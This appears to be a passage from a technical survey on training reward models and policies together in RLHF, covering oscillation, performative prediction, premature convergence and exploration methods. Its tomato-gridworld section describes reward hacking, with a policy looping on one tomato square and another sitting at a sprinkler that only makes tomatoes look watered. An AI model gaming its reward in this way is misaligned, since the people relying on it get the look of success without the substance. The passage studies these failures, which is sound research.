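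A strong penalty stabilises the loop but leaves the true reward lower than smaller moves do. The run settles at a true reward of −0.44 with c = 4, compared with −0.11 with c = 1 and half-sized moves.

This example also shows why the warning from Ackermann and colleagues matters. The run with c = 1 diverges even though the reward is the best available line for the current policy in every round.

### Why smaller steps work here but not in a GAN

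If the policy moves a fraction α of the way to its new optimum in each round, its distance from the fixed point is multiplied by 1 − α(1 + 2/c) each time. With c = 1, the run converges for any α below 2/3 and reaches the fixed point in one round when α = 1/3. For any positive c, the run converges if α is small enough.

The line's slope equals the true reward's slope at the current mean, so a policy that takes only a small step between refits climbs the true reward minus the penalty. The line is wrong further away, but it is refit before the policy moves that far.

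In the Dirac-GAN, smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't stop it, because neither learner has anything pulling it back to equilibrium. The straight-line example does have such a pull, even if the reward lags behind the policy. Suppose c = 1 and both learners take tiny steps at the same time, with the slope moving towards its best value at rate 1:

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = w - m, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = 2(1-m) - w$$

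The Jacobian is

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its eigenvalues are −1 ± 1.41i. The bottom-left entry isn't zero, because the reward model is misspecified, so the pair rotates. But the −1 entries on the diagonal damp the rotation, and the distance from the solution shrinks by about 99% on each lap. Even without the penalty, the eigenvalues are −0.5 ± 1.32i, because the reward model's own fitting still provides damping.

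The example of three people with conflicting rankings behaves more like a GAN. If the reward model refits completely after every tiny policy step, and the reference policy writes A, B and C equally often, the dynamics near that equal mix have eigenvalues −β/3 ± 0.128i. Only the KL penalty damps the rotation. With β = 0 the eigenvalues are purely imaginary, as in the Dirac-GAN, and smaller steps can't add damping. If the policy instead optimises each reward completely before the reward model refits, it spirals inwards only if β is above about 0.385.

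Munos and colleagues avoid the moving reward by replacing it with a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts which one people prefer. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best-fitting preference model doesn't depend on the policy, so developers could keep it and add to it in later rounds instead of relearning it. But when data is limited, it will be less accurate on answers the policy rarely produces.

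This alone doesn't remove the circling. Training now aims for a Nash equilibrium, a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average. Under common training methods, the policy can keep circling that equilibrium, and only its average over training converges. Nash-MD, the method in the paper, compares the policy's answers with those of a blend of the policy and the reference policy. Munos and colleagues prove that the latest policy in Nash-MD converges to the equilibrium of the KL-penalised game. The proof covers policies that store a separate probability for each answer, which a language model doesn't do.

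### The theory of repeated retraining

The condition c > 2 is a special case of a more general result. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that change what they predict. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model, the new data partly reflect the old model's predictions.

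A reward model is in the same position. It predicts people's choices, but the policy trained on it writes the answers that people will compare next. Let G(φ) be the reward that results from training a policy on φ, collecting comparisons from it and refitting. Perdomo and colleagues prove that

$$\|G(\phi) - G(\phi')\| \le \frac{\varepsilon B}{\gamma}\,\|\phi - \phi'\|$$

The constant ε limits how far the data distribution shifts when the parameters change by one unit. The constant B limits how quickly the loss's gradient changes with the data or the parameters. The loss must also be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least γ everywhere.

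If εB/γ is below 1, retraining is a contraction, so each round brings any two starting points closer together, and all of them lead to the same fixed point. Perdomo and colleagues call this point performatively stable. At a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance from the stable point at least a thousandfold.

The straight-line example fits this theorem if the reward model learns its slope by minimising half the squared error, which gives B = γ = 1. A reward with slope w moves the policy to w/c, where the best slope is 2(1 − w/c). The new slope changes by 2/c for each unit of change in the old one, so ε = 2/c and the ratio is below 1 exactly when c > 2. The penalty stabilises the loop by making the policy, and therefore the next round's data, less sensitive to the reward.

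At a low β, a language model's policy can be extremely sensitive to small changes in reward. With two answers and a 50–50 reference policy, the chance of picking the higher-scoring answer is σ(g/β), where g is the gap in reward. Near g = 0, raising the gap by 0.01 raises that chance by 0.25 percentage points at β = 1 and by about 25 points at β = 0.01.

Retraining can fail in other ways. In one example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower. Each retrained model predicts the outcome that the last one caused, so the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Unlike the straight-line example, this one has no stable point. In another of their examples, the loss has no curvature, so the best parameter is always at one end of its allowed range, and retraining makes it jump between −1 and 1 however small ε is.

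Neural reward models don't meet the theorem's conditions, because their loss isn't convex in the network's parameters. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), retraining isn't guaranteed to converge if any of the conditions fails. A run can still converge without that guarantee. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence for some losses that aren't convex in the parameters, using a different assumption about how the data respond.

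Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, drop the assumptions about how the data respond. They consider a learner whose average regret shrinks to zero, meaning that in hindsight no fixed model would have done much better on the data it saw. If the learner picks one of its past models at random each time, that mixture is approximately stable. Finding a single stable model can be much harder. It is PPAD-complete when εB/γ is clearly above 1, and researchers know of no efficient method for the general case.

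A run that alternates between two rewards is not a stable mixture. With c = 2, the reward's slope switches between 2 and 0, and each time the other value fits the policy's new answers. A fixed slope of 1 would have had a quarter of the squared error. A stable mixture would also require developers to keep many reward models, and it is stable only on average, much like GANs that circle while their averages converge.

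### Is the stable point a good one?

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model from an optimal one, which has the lowest loss once its own effect on the data is included. They prove that the two are close if the loss is strongly convex and the data respond only weakly to the model. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the only stable model, which has the highest loss of any model.

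The learned reward model that is optimal in this sense isn't necessarily the one developers want, because low prediction error is only a means to a good policy. Solving the previous section's bilevel objective gives this kind of optimum, which understates the gap in reward in the example with two answers. Ordinary retraining instead reaches a stable point with the correct gap, which gives the better policy in that example.

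Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extend the theory to policies that change their own environment and rewards. A delivery robot, for example, might change how pedestrians behave. They prove that repeated optimisation converges if the objective includes a large enough penalty, which plays the role of c. The penalty's weight λ must satisfy

$$\lambda > \frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r + 5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}$$

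where S is the number of states, ε_r and ε_p measure how strongly the rewards and the environment's dynamics respond to the policy, and γ is now the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. With ten states, γ = 0.9, fixed dynamics and ε_r = 0.01, λ has to be above about 76,000. A penalty that large would swamp rewards of ordinary size, so the theorem supports the principle that a strong enough penalty stabilises retraining but is no help in choosing one.

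*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises this approach and its successors for settling for a stable policy when a better one may exist. That criticism makes sense when the policy changes the true rewards. In RLHF, the policy changes the learned reward, but the true reward stays the same as long as people's preferences do, so a policy that influenced the learned reward to raise its own score would be a failure.

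### Oscillation in the tomato gridworld

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a policy that got worse after new preferences arrived and then improved again. One of the paper's four test environments is a small grid in which a robot has 100 steps to water tomatoes. The true reward function rewards the first visit to each tomato, and the researchers used it to simulate the preference labels.

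The comparison method, Online-RLHF, is based on the 2017 system of Christiano and colleagues. In each round it collected 361 preferences between whole runs, choosing the pairs on which its five reward networks disagreed most. It then reset the networks to new random parameters, trained them on all the preferences collected so far, and trained a new policy.

After 1,800 preferences, or about five rounds, the learned reward was positive every time the robot entered a tomato square, so the policy stayed at a single tomato and collected the same reward repeatedly. The mistake is understandable because in many of the labelled pairs, the run with more visits to tomato squares was also the better one.

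Online-RLHF's true performance in this environment fell after some rounds and rose after others. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to small changes in the reward causing large changes in the policy. They also report that the methods they compared against oscillated or got worse in traffic-control and pandemic-policy simulations. A developer without access to the true reward wouldn't know which round to stop at.

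### Misspecification or too little data?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call a reward misspecified whenever the policy that maximises it does badly. Misspecification can also mean, more narrowly, that the model can't represent the true reward, but this probably doesn't explain the tomato loop. They define the true reward for each step from the state before, the action and the state after. The learned reward takes the same inputs, and its networks have five hidden layers of 512 units, which should be enough to learn that only the first visit counts.

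A more likely cause is a lack of the right data. Each label compares two complete runs without identifying the steps that made one better. If runs with more visits also water more tomatoes, a reward for every visit fits the labels just as well as a reward for first visits only. Comparing a looping run with one that tours the garden would show which reward is correct, but the data may not include looping runs until a policy has learned to loop.

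Online-RLHF keeps its old comparisons, which also counts against the straight-line explanation. In the straight-line example, each refit uses only the latest policy's answers, so the reward can return to an earlier error. In Online-RLHF, once the labels have penalised looping, later refits should continue to penalise it, so each drop could come from a new error. The paper doesn't report whether the looping policy came back after later rounds had corrected it, which would help settle the question.

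Some of the movement may also be due to chance. The reward networks and the policy both start from new random parameters in every round, and the main curves average only three runs. One test would be to refit the reward several times on the same preferences and measure how much the resulting policies differ. Another would be to add many comparisons that include looping runs. If repeated visits were still rewarded, misspecification would become the better explanation.

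### Repairing a reward instead of relearning it

The paper's own method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), starts with a handwritten reward and learns only a correction to it. In the tomato gridworld, the handwritten reward also gives the robot credit for standing at a sprinkler, where the tomatoes look watered even when they aren't. The best policy for this reward goes to the sprinkler and stays there.

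In each round, PBRR trains a policy on the current reward and collects 19 runs from it. It also collects 19 runs from a fixed reference policy, which in this environment waters only some of the tomatoes. The simulated human compares every run from one policy with every run from the other, which gives 361 preferences. PBRR then fits a correction g, which it adds to the handwritten reward, by minimising

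$$L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 L^{+} + \lambda_2 L^{-}$$

L_pref is the usual preference loss. L⁺ penalises any correction to either run in pairs that the handwritten reward already ranks correctly. L⁻ penalises corrections to only the preferred run in pairs that the handwritten reward ranks wrongly. Lowering the score of the run that people rejected is therefore the least penalised way to fix a wrong ranking.

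Suppose the handwritten reward gives 10 points for staying at the sprinkler, 9 for watering every tomato and 3 for the reference policy's partial job. The policy goes to the sprinkler, but people prefer the partial job. PBRR lowers the sprinkler's score below 3, so the next policy waters every tomato. The ordinary loss could instead fix the ranking by raising the partial job's score above 10, and the next policy would copy the reference. Similarly, when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed PBRR's two extra loss terms, the policy returned to the squares that the reference visits and didn't explore the rest of the grid. In all four environments, removing the terms made training less stable and the policy earned less true reward.

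The straight-line example suggests another reason PBRR is steadier. Suppose the reward model's training includes a penalty of (λ/2)(w − w₀)² for moving its slope w away from a handwritten slope w₀. Each round then multiplies the distance from the fixed point by −2/(c(1 + λ)). With c = 1 and λ = 2, this factor is −2/3, so a run that would diverge without the penalty converges. But with a poor handwritten slope, such as 4, the run settles at m = 2, where the true reward is −1, no better than at the start. PBRR reduces this problem by weakening its extra terms as it collects more pairs that the handwritten reward ranks correctly. In the straight-line example, weakening the penalty would also remove the damping.

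PBRR matched or beat every comparison method in all four environments. The researchers later added six runs per method to the original three. In every environment except traffic control, PBRR was then significantly better than each alternative at some point in training. No alternative significantly beat it once preference collection had begun.

PBRR depends on a useful handwritten reward. When the researchers replaced that reward with a random network in the tomato gridworld, PBRR didn't reach near-optimal performance. The reference policy seems to matter less, since a randomly initialised one worked about as well. All the preferences were simulated, and making the simulated choices noisier by doubling their temperature reduced performance in the gridworld.

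Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that if PBRR's policy is the same in two successive rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes noiseless preferences, a reward that agrees with all of them, and comparisons between every possible pair of runs from the two policies. It doesn't show that the policy will ever stop changing, so it doesn't rule out oscillation. It also doesn't guarantee that PBRR finds the best policy. In one of their examples, PBRR corrects a single error, finds an action that beats the reference and stops there, although a better action exists. The reward already ranks the chosen action above the reference, so nothing leads PBRR to try the better one.

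## Premature convergence to a wrong early reward

The PBRR policy got stuck on a second-best action because nothing in its data showed that a better one existed. Joint training can get stuck in the same way after a few unlucky labels, even when the reward model could represent people's preferences perfectly.

The policy moves towards behaviour that the early reward overrates and stops producing behaviour that it underrates, so later comparisons no longer reveal the mistake. Casper and colleagues class this problem as "tractable", meaning that better methods could fix it within RLHF. They present it as one side of a dilemma, the other being that a reward fitted only to old data is likely to be wrong about new behaviour.

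The term "auto-induced distributional shift" comes from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) and means a change in an algorithm's input data that the algorithm itself causes. A news recommender, for example, can improve its score by predicting clicks better or by driving away the users whose clicks are hard to predict. The shift isn't always harmful. A good collision alarm makes collisions rarer in its own data by helping to prevent them.

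Krueger and colleagues studied a different risk, that a learning algorithm might exploit such a shift to raise its score. In their simplest tests, ordinary gradient descent did not do this, but it sometimes did once they added population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst learners with copies of the best. Premature convergence needs no such incentive. Underrated answers disappear only because their scores are low, and the policy gains nothing from their absence. Krueger and colleagues' 2020 experiments are therefore not evidence for the RLHF version of the problem, which Casper and colleagues argue for without an experiment of their own. Later work has added proofs for simplified settings and some tests on language models.

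### Two answers and three unlucky labels

In this invented example, a prompt has two possible answers, and the starting policy writes each half the time. The better answer's true reward is one point higher, so people prefer it 73% of the time. The first three comparisons all favor the worse answer, which happens about 1 time in 50. Three identical results would make the fitted reward gap infinite, so the developer adds half a win to each side, a common correction. The worse answer's fitted reward is then higher by log(3.5/0.5) = 1.95 points.

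The best policy for this reward gives each answer a weight proportional to e^(r/β), so the better answer's share is 1/(1 + e^(2/β)). The last column shows what changes if the starting policy already writes the better answer 90% of the time.

| β | Better answer's share | Pairs that compare the two answers | Same, from a 90% start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 1 in 5 | 1 in 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 1 in 28 | 1 in 4 |
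| 0.2 | 0.0045% | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 0.1 | 0.0000002% | 1 in 240 million | 1 in 27 million |

The remaining pairs contain the same answer twice, so their labels can't correct the error.

How long the mistake lasts also depends on how far one useful label moves the reward. If the developer refits on all the comparisons so far, a single win for the better answer cuts the worse answer's lead from about 2 points to log(3.5/1.5) = 0.85. At β = 0.2, this raises the rate of useful pairs from 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 36, so nearly all the delay is the wait for the first useful pair. If the label on that pair also favors the worse answer, which happens 27% of the time, the next wait is even longer. With interleaved training, each label moves the reward only slightly, so recovery takes many useful labels.

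The policy never completely stops writing the better answer, so this run would recover eventually. The wrong reward and its policy are therefore not strictly a fixed point, though they look like one over a run of ordinary length. The 11,000 pairs also have to come from this one prompt. In practice, a correction would probably have to come from labels on similar prompts, but the reward model could spread the original error to those prompts too.

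With more than two answers, an overrated answer is easier to correct than an underrated one. Suppose a good, a fair and a poor answer have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, but the early reward model scores them −1, 1 and 1. At β = 0.2, a policy that started out writing all three equally often now writes almost only the fair and poor answers, in about equal shares. People compare those two, and the poor answer's score falls to 0. The good answer's score stays at −1 because the policy almost never writes it. The policy ends up writing the fair answer 99% of the time. Because the reward model ranks nearly every pair of fresh samples from the policy correctly, its accuracy on them would not reveal the problem.

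### When the correction comes too late

Correcting the reward may not be enough. Suppose that, in the example with two answers, someone replaces the wrong reward with the true one after the policy has adapted to the mistake. Let p be the better answer's share and θ = log(p/(1 − p)). With plain policy gradients and very small steps, the policy follows

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = p(1-p)\,(1-\beta\theta)$$

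The 1 in the bracket is the true reward gap, and −βθ is the KL penalty's pull towards the 50–50 starting policy. Both terms push the policy towards the better answer, but they are multiplied by p(1 − p), which is tiny when the policy almost always writes the same answer. Returning to even odds takes about 27 units of time if the policy adapted at β = 0.5, and about 7,900 if it adapted at β = 0.2. In real training, the policy learns from sampled answers, and after adapting at β = 0.2 it writes the better answer about once in 22,000 attempts.

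Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version. Their key quantity is reward variance, which measures how much the learned reward differs between answers that the policy is likely to write. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The bound holds however accurate the reward model is, because accuracy depends only on how the model ranks answers. Razin and colleagues also show that a policy can improve arbitrarily more slowly with a perfectly accurate reward than with a very inaccurate one that has higher variance. For this reason, a learned reward sometimes gave better results than the true reward in their experiments, which used models of up to 8 billion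 parameters.

Their theorem assumes a fixed reward and a policy that starts at the reference policy, so it doesn't directly cover a policy recovering from a mistake. The KL penalty helps such a policy recover. At β = 0.2, the penalty's pull is initially twice as strong as the true reward's, and the figure of 7,900 units already includes this help. Reinforcement learning also tends to reduce the variety of a model's outputs, which Casper and colleagues list as a separate problem but which makes premature convergence worse. Runs that train in repeated rounds can also fail to recover from early errors.

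Both failures differ from an ordinary local optimum, where the reward is fixed and every small change to the policy lowers the score, but some larger change would raise it. For example, a robot that hops steadily may fall if it changes its gait slightly, even though running would be faster.

| Problem | Learned reward's ranking | State of the policy | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward never corrected | Wrong | Best possible for the learned reward | Comparisons that include the missing answer |
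| Variety lost | Right | Small changes help, but learning is extremely slow | Examples of the better answer, or a more varied policy |
| Local optimum | Right | Every small change lowers the score | A wider search or a different starting point |

A stronger optimiser would not fix an uncorrected reward, because the policy is already doing what that reward favours. A developer who suspects that the policy is missing a particular answer can write it by hand, ask people to compare it with the policy's usual answer, and check whether the reward model agrees with them. The reward is wrong if the model disagrees; otherwise, the problem lies with the policy.

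### What passive sampling can miss

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that a policy's own randomness is not always enough to find a better answer. They analyse online DPO, which samples two answers from the current policy, collects a preference between them and updates the policy on all the comparisons so far. They call this passive exploration because nothing in the method encourages new kinds of answer.

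Their proof uses two answers with rewards of 1 and ½. The starting policy writes the better one with probability ε = e^(−1/(8β)), and the algorithm can choose between only two policies, the starting one and the best one. As long as every pair contains the worse answer twice, both policies have the same loss, log 2 per pair, so the algorithm may keep the starting policy. Each pair has at most a 2ε chance of including the better answer. The better answer can therefore stay unseen, with a probability of roughly a third when ε is small, for as many as

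$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds. Throughout that time, the policy's KL-penalised reward is at least ⅛ below the best possible. The formula gives only 6 rounds at β = 0.05, but 134,000 at β = 0.01.

This proof doesn't involve a wrong early reward. The algorithm has learned nothing about the better answer, which was rare from the start. The result also depends on a tie, since both policies fit the data equally well and the proof lets the algorithm keep the worse one.

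Xie and colleagues also claim, without proof, that drawing both answers from the current policy can fail even when the starting policy covers the good answers well. This failure is closer to premature convergence. The example with three unlucky labels shows how it can happen, since the run lost the better answer even though its starting policy wrote that answer half the time.

### Do a KL penalty and a good starting model prevent this?

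A KL penalty may protect against premature convergence, because the best policy under it never gives up an answer completely. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every answer keeps at least e^(−1/β) of its starting probability, where β is the weight of the penalty. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this floor in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* to prove that an algorithm can do well by acting on its current estimate, with no bonus for exploration. Its regret, the total over all rounds of how far its policies fall short of the best KL-penalised policy, grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The earlier bound for their general preference model grew with the square root.

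*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) proves a stronger result for a less demanding measure of regret. The measure depends only on which answer the learned reward ranks highest, not on how often the policy writes that answer. By this measure, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long training continues, even if all the compared answers come from the current policy. The proof assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward, that the best answer leads all others by a clear margin, and that the reference policy never changes.

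These results rule out permanent failure under their assumptions, but they allow a very long delay. Wu and colleagues' main bound includes a factor of e^(1/β), which is about 150 at β = 0.2, 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 10^43 at β = 0.01. Kang's proof relies on a similar floor on an answer's probability. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.2, that probability may fall to about 1/22,000 of its starting value, so a fixed limit on total regret could still be very large. The proofs therefore don't conflict with the one from Xie and colleagues, in which the delay also grows exponentially as β shrinks.

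Both proofs also assume that the policy reaches the exact optimum for each new reward. They therefore leave out the slow recovery described above, since a policy that always jumped to the optimum would write the better answer again as soon as the reward was right. A real policy may also stop well short of the optimum, in which case it keeps more variety than the table shows.

The penalty has so little effect at a low β because it averages over the answers the policy writes, and an answer the policy has stopped writing adds nothing to that average. Dropping one of two equally likely answers adds at most β log 2 to the penalty, which is 0.14 points at β = 0.2. In the example, dropping the better answer raises the average learned reward by one point.

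A good starting model helps by a fixed factor, while the effect of the error grows exponentially as β falls. Starting at 90% instead of 50% makes useful pairs about nine times as common at low β (last column of the earlier table). But the starting policy would have to favour the better answer by 22,000 to 1 to keep the two answers equally likely at β = 0.2, and a policy that good would hardly need training.

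Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that, when developers fit the reward once, RLHF needs its starting policy to cover only policies within a certain KL distance, whereas DPO on a fixed dataset needs it to cover every policy. This supports using a KL penalty, but they also warn that the probabilities of individual answers can change greatly even when the KL divergence is small. With a divergence of 1, an answer that makes up 10% of the policy's output could be about 22,000 times more likely than at the start, so the labels may never have covered it. Joint training deals well with that problem because people soon see an answer that the policy writes so often, but it does much less for an answer that has become 22,000 times less likely.

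The guarantees also weaken if developers update the reference policy to the latest policy after each round, because the floor then moves too. In the example at β = 0.5, one pair in 28 is useful after the first round. If no useful pair corrects the reward, the share falls to about one in 1,500 after the second round and one in 81,000 after the third.

Drawing one answer of each pair from the starting policy and the other from the current policy works much better here than raising β. The algorithm analysed by Wu and colleagues does this. In the example, it makes exactly half of all pairs useful at any β. The benefit depends on the starting policy. If that policy produced the better answer only 1% of the time, and the current policy almost never did, about one pair in 100 would be useful.

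### Looking for informative comparisons

Other remedies make the policy deliberately try answers whose value is uncertain. Most follow a principle called optimism, which means acting on the most favourable view that the data still allow. The policy earns a high reward if that view is right, and the new labels show the mistake if it is wrong.

Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), the method from Xie and colleagues, adds one term to online DPO's loss:

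$$\alpha\sum_{i}\log\pi(\tilde y_i)$$

Here ỹ_i is the answer in pair i that came from the starting policy, and α sets the bonus's strength. Lowering the loss makes those answers less likely, which pushes the policy towards new ones. In the proof's two-answer case, both policies fit an uninformative pair equally well, but the bonus favours the best policy because it writes the worse answer far less often. XPO therefore switches to the best policy after the first such pair, and the next pair will very probably contain both answers.

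XPO's guarantee has no factor of e^(1/β). The number of comparisons XPO needs grows with a measure called coverability, which is at most 2 when there are two answers. The guarantee assumes that the algorithm finds the exact minimum of its loss. According to the XPO paper, this should become harder as β falls.

They also tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, over three rounds with β = 0.1. XPO scored 29.4 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 27.3 and 24.9 for the same procedure without the bonus. On school mathematics, XPO scored 76.0, the version without the bonus 72.9, and the starting model 73.5. The chat results could be noise, since Xie and colleagues warn that win rates can differ by three to four points between random seeds. They also drew both answers from the current policy, unlike in the main algorithm, and set the bonus to zero in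 the last round. The experiment doesn't show whether a run using XPO can recover from a wrong early reward.

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, apply optimism to the reward model. The textbook approach adds a bonus to each answer's estimated reward in proportion to its uncertainty, but reliable confidence intervals are extremely hard to construct for large neural networks. Cen and colleagues avoid them by changing how they fit the reward:

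$$\hat r = \arg\min_r\Big[\ell(r,D) - \alpha\max_\pi J(r,\pi)\Big]$$

The first term is the usual preference loss, summed over the data D. The second favours rewards under which the best policy would score highly. The reward must also average zero over the answers of a fixed "calibration" policy, which stops the fit from simply raising every answer's score.

The choice of that policy matters a great deal in the example with three unlucky labels. If it writes each answer half the time, the bonus works out as

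$$\alpha\beta\log\cosh\!\left(\frac{g}{2\beta}\right)$$

where g is the learned gap between the answers. This depends only on the size of the gap, so it rewards a bigger lead for the worse answer as much as one for the better answer. It can never reverse the early mistake, and actually strengthens it. If the calibration policy is instead the current one, which almost always writes the worse answer, the bonus becomes large only when the better answer's score rises above the other's. In that case, any α above about 3 outweighs the three bad labels.

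The theory is consistent with this. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* gives a regret bound for the version with a fixed calibration policy that includes a factor of e^(2R + R/β), where R limits the size of the rewards. With R = 1, the factor is about 1,100 at β = 0.2 and 163,000 at β = 0.1. The textbook also describes a refinement by Li and Yan (2025) that calibrates against the current policy and draws the two answers from successive policies. For a finite set of answers, this refinement avoids the exponential factor, and its regret grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)) over T rounds.

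Some methods estimate uncertainty directly, usually by training several reward models and measuring how much they disagree. Casper and colleagues suggest tracking this disagreement during training as a warning sign. Developers can also use it to choose which answers people compare, as Asghari and colleagues do with a 9-billion-parameter model. But if all the candidates come from the current policy, developers can only choose among answers that policy still produces. In the two-answer example, a set of 16 candidates includes the better answer 25% of the time at β = 0.5, but 0.07% of the time at β = 0.2. One extra candidate from the starting policy would be the better answer half the time.

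## How often to update the reward during policy training

Anyone who trains a policy and its reward together has to decide how fast each should learn. Their relative speed is the rate at which the reward model approaches its best fit to the current data, divided by the rate at which the policy approaches its best response to the current reward. Update counts alone don't measure this ratio, because learning rates differ and more updates can't make a reward model more current than its latest labels.

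If the reward model is updated too rarely, the policy has time to exploit its errors. Updating more often helps only up to a point, because when updates are too frequent, each version depends on a few recent labels, and the policy is trained on a noisy reward that keeps changing.

### The trade-off in the straight-line example

The earlier example in which a straight line stands in for a curved reward shows both problems. The policy's mean answer length is m, the learned reward has slope w, and the true reward is −(m − 1)². With c = 1 and a relative speed of κ, the two learners follow

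$$\frac{dm}{dt} = w - m, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = \kappa\,\big[2(1-m) - w\big]$$

Training starts at m = 0 with w = 2, the best slope for the starting answers. Real labels are noisy, so the last two columns include random noise in the slope's target, 2(1 − m). Averaged over one unit of time, this noise has a standard deviation of 1.

| Relative speed κ | Greatest mean length, no noise | True reward there | Time with the slope's sign wrong, after settling | Average true reward, after settling |
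|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.88 | −0.78 | Almost none | −0.11 |
| 0.1 | 1.54 | −0.29 | Almost none | −0.13 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 12% | −0.19 |
| 10 | 0.67 | −0.11 | 38% | −0.26 |

At a relative speed of 0.01, the policy passes the best length and nearly reaches 2, where the original slope would send it. It then takes about 87 units of time to return to within 0.1 of the fixed point at 2/3. At a relative speed of 0.1, the return takes about 9 units. At 10, the policy doesn't overshoot, but the slope favours shorter answers 38% of the time, even though longer answers would be better at the fixed point.

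Halving the noise takes four times as many labels. In this example, the best schedule would update the reward quickly at first, while the policy is changing, and slowly later. Ziegler and colleagues similarly collected most of their labels early.

### Stale value estimates

Many reinforcement-learning methods train a third model, called a value model, to predict how much reward the policy will earn from a given point on. The policy then learns from the difference between the actual reward and this prediction. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for language models, in which developers freeze the reward model to keep the objective constant but continue training the value model because its predictions depend on the current policy. If the reward changes too, that also makes the value model's predictions out of date.

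Suppose a refit adds ten points to every answer's reward, which the Bradley–Terry loss allows. The value model still predicts the old rewards, so every answer looks ten points better than expected, and training reinforces good and bad answers alike. Over many samples the effects of the extra ten points cancel, but in a small batch they can outweigh a one-point difference between two answers.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models, avoids this problem. It samples several answers to the same prompt and subtracts their average score from each, so a constant shift in the scores cancels out immediately. SAVE, the method from *The Flip Side of RLHF*, keeps a learned estimate but recalibrates it to the group's average at every step.

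Stored rewards can also go out of date. On-policy methods learn only from the current policy's behaviour, but off-policy methods also reuse old steps from a replay buffer, along with the rewards assigned at the time. In an invented example, an early reward model gives a robot 1 point per step for standing still, and a later version corrects this to 0. Half of the saved standing-still steps still have the old score, so their average reward is 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimated value of standing still forever is 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50 points. Walking earns 0.4 points per step and is worth 40, so the robot keeps standing still even though the current reward model gives it 0 points for doing so.

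Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, solve this by relabelling the entire buffer with the new reward model every time it changes. In the example, the reward for standing still drops to 0 and the reward for walking stays at 40. Relabelling takes little extra work because the reward model does it, without asking people again.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on simulated robots, with ten runs per method and a scripted teacher that compared clips according to the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE did as well on three walking and running tasks as the same off-policy algorithm trained on the true reward. They also rebuilt the 2017 system of Christiano and colleagues with a newer on-policy algorithm. Even with up to 2,100 comparisons, the rebuilt system did worse than the same on-policy algorithm trained on the true reward. On-policy methods cope better with a changing reward,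 but they need much more fresh experience.

In an ablation on a four-legged walking task, relabelling improved performance significantly. Performance improved further when the robot first spent 10,000 steps seeking out varied situations without any labels. This exploration also gave the teacher better clips to judge, because a random policy does little worth comparing.

The ablation covers one task, and it shows that stale scores are harmful but not how often to refit the reward. Relabelling corrects only the data, so the value network starts from its old estimates and needs further training before they match the new reward.

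### Four schedules with one language model

Asghari and colleagues compared the three schedules from the first section (fitting the reward once, refitting it in rounds, and interleaving) with a fourth, which adds uncertainty-guided queries to interleaving.

The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model already trained on example answers. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and trained on real human choices, simulated the human choices. It scored both answers in a pair, and the winner was drawn at random using the Bradley–Terry probability from those scores. The researchers used 200,000 prompts for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 1,000 for the final evaluation.

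In each interleaved step, the policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts, and the simulated human compares two of them, chosen at random, for each prompt. The reward model takes one gradient step on those 64 choices. The policy then takes two steps. The first uses the labelled pairs, plus the answers with the highest and lowest learned rewards. The second uses 64 new prompts without labels, and pairs the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest.

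The reward model always updates before the policy, as in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, so the policy trains on a reward that reflects the latest labels.

For a prompt X and answers Y and Y′, the policy's update is

$$\Delta\theta = \Big(p_\phi(Y \succ Y') - \tfrac12 + \varepsilon\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(Y|X) \;-\; \beta\sum_{\ell}\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\bar\theta}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)_\ell$$

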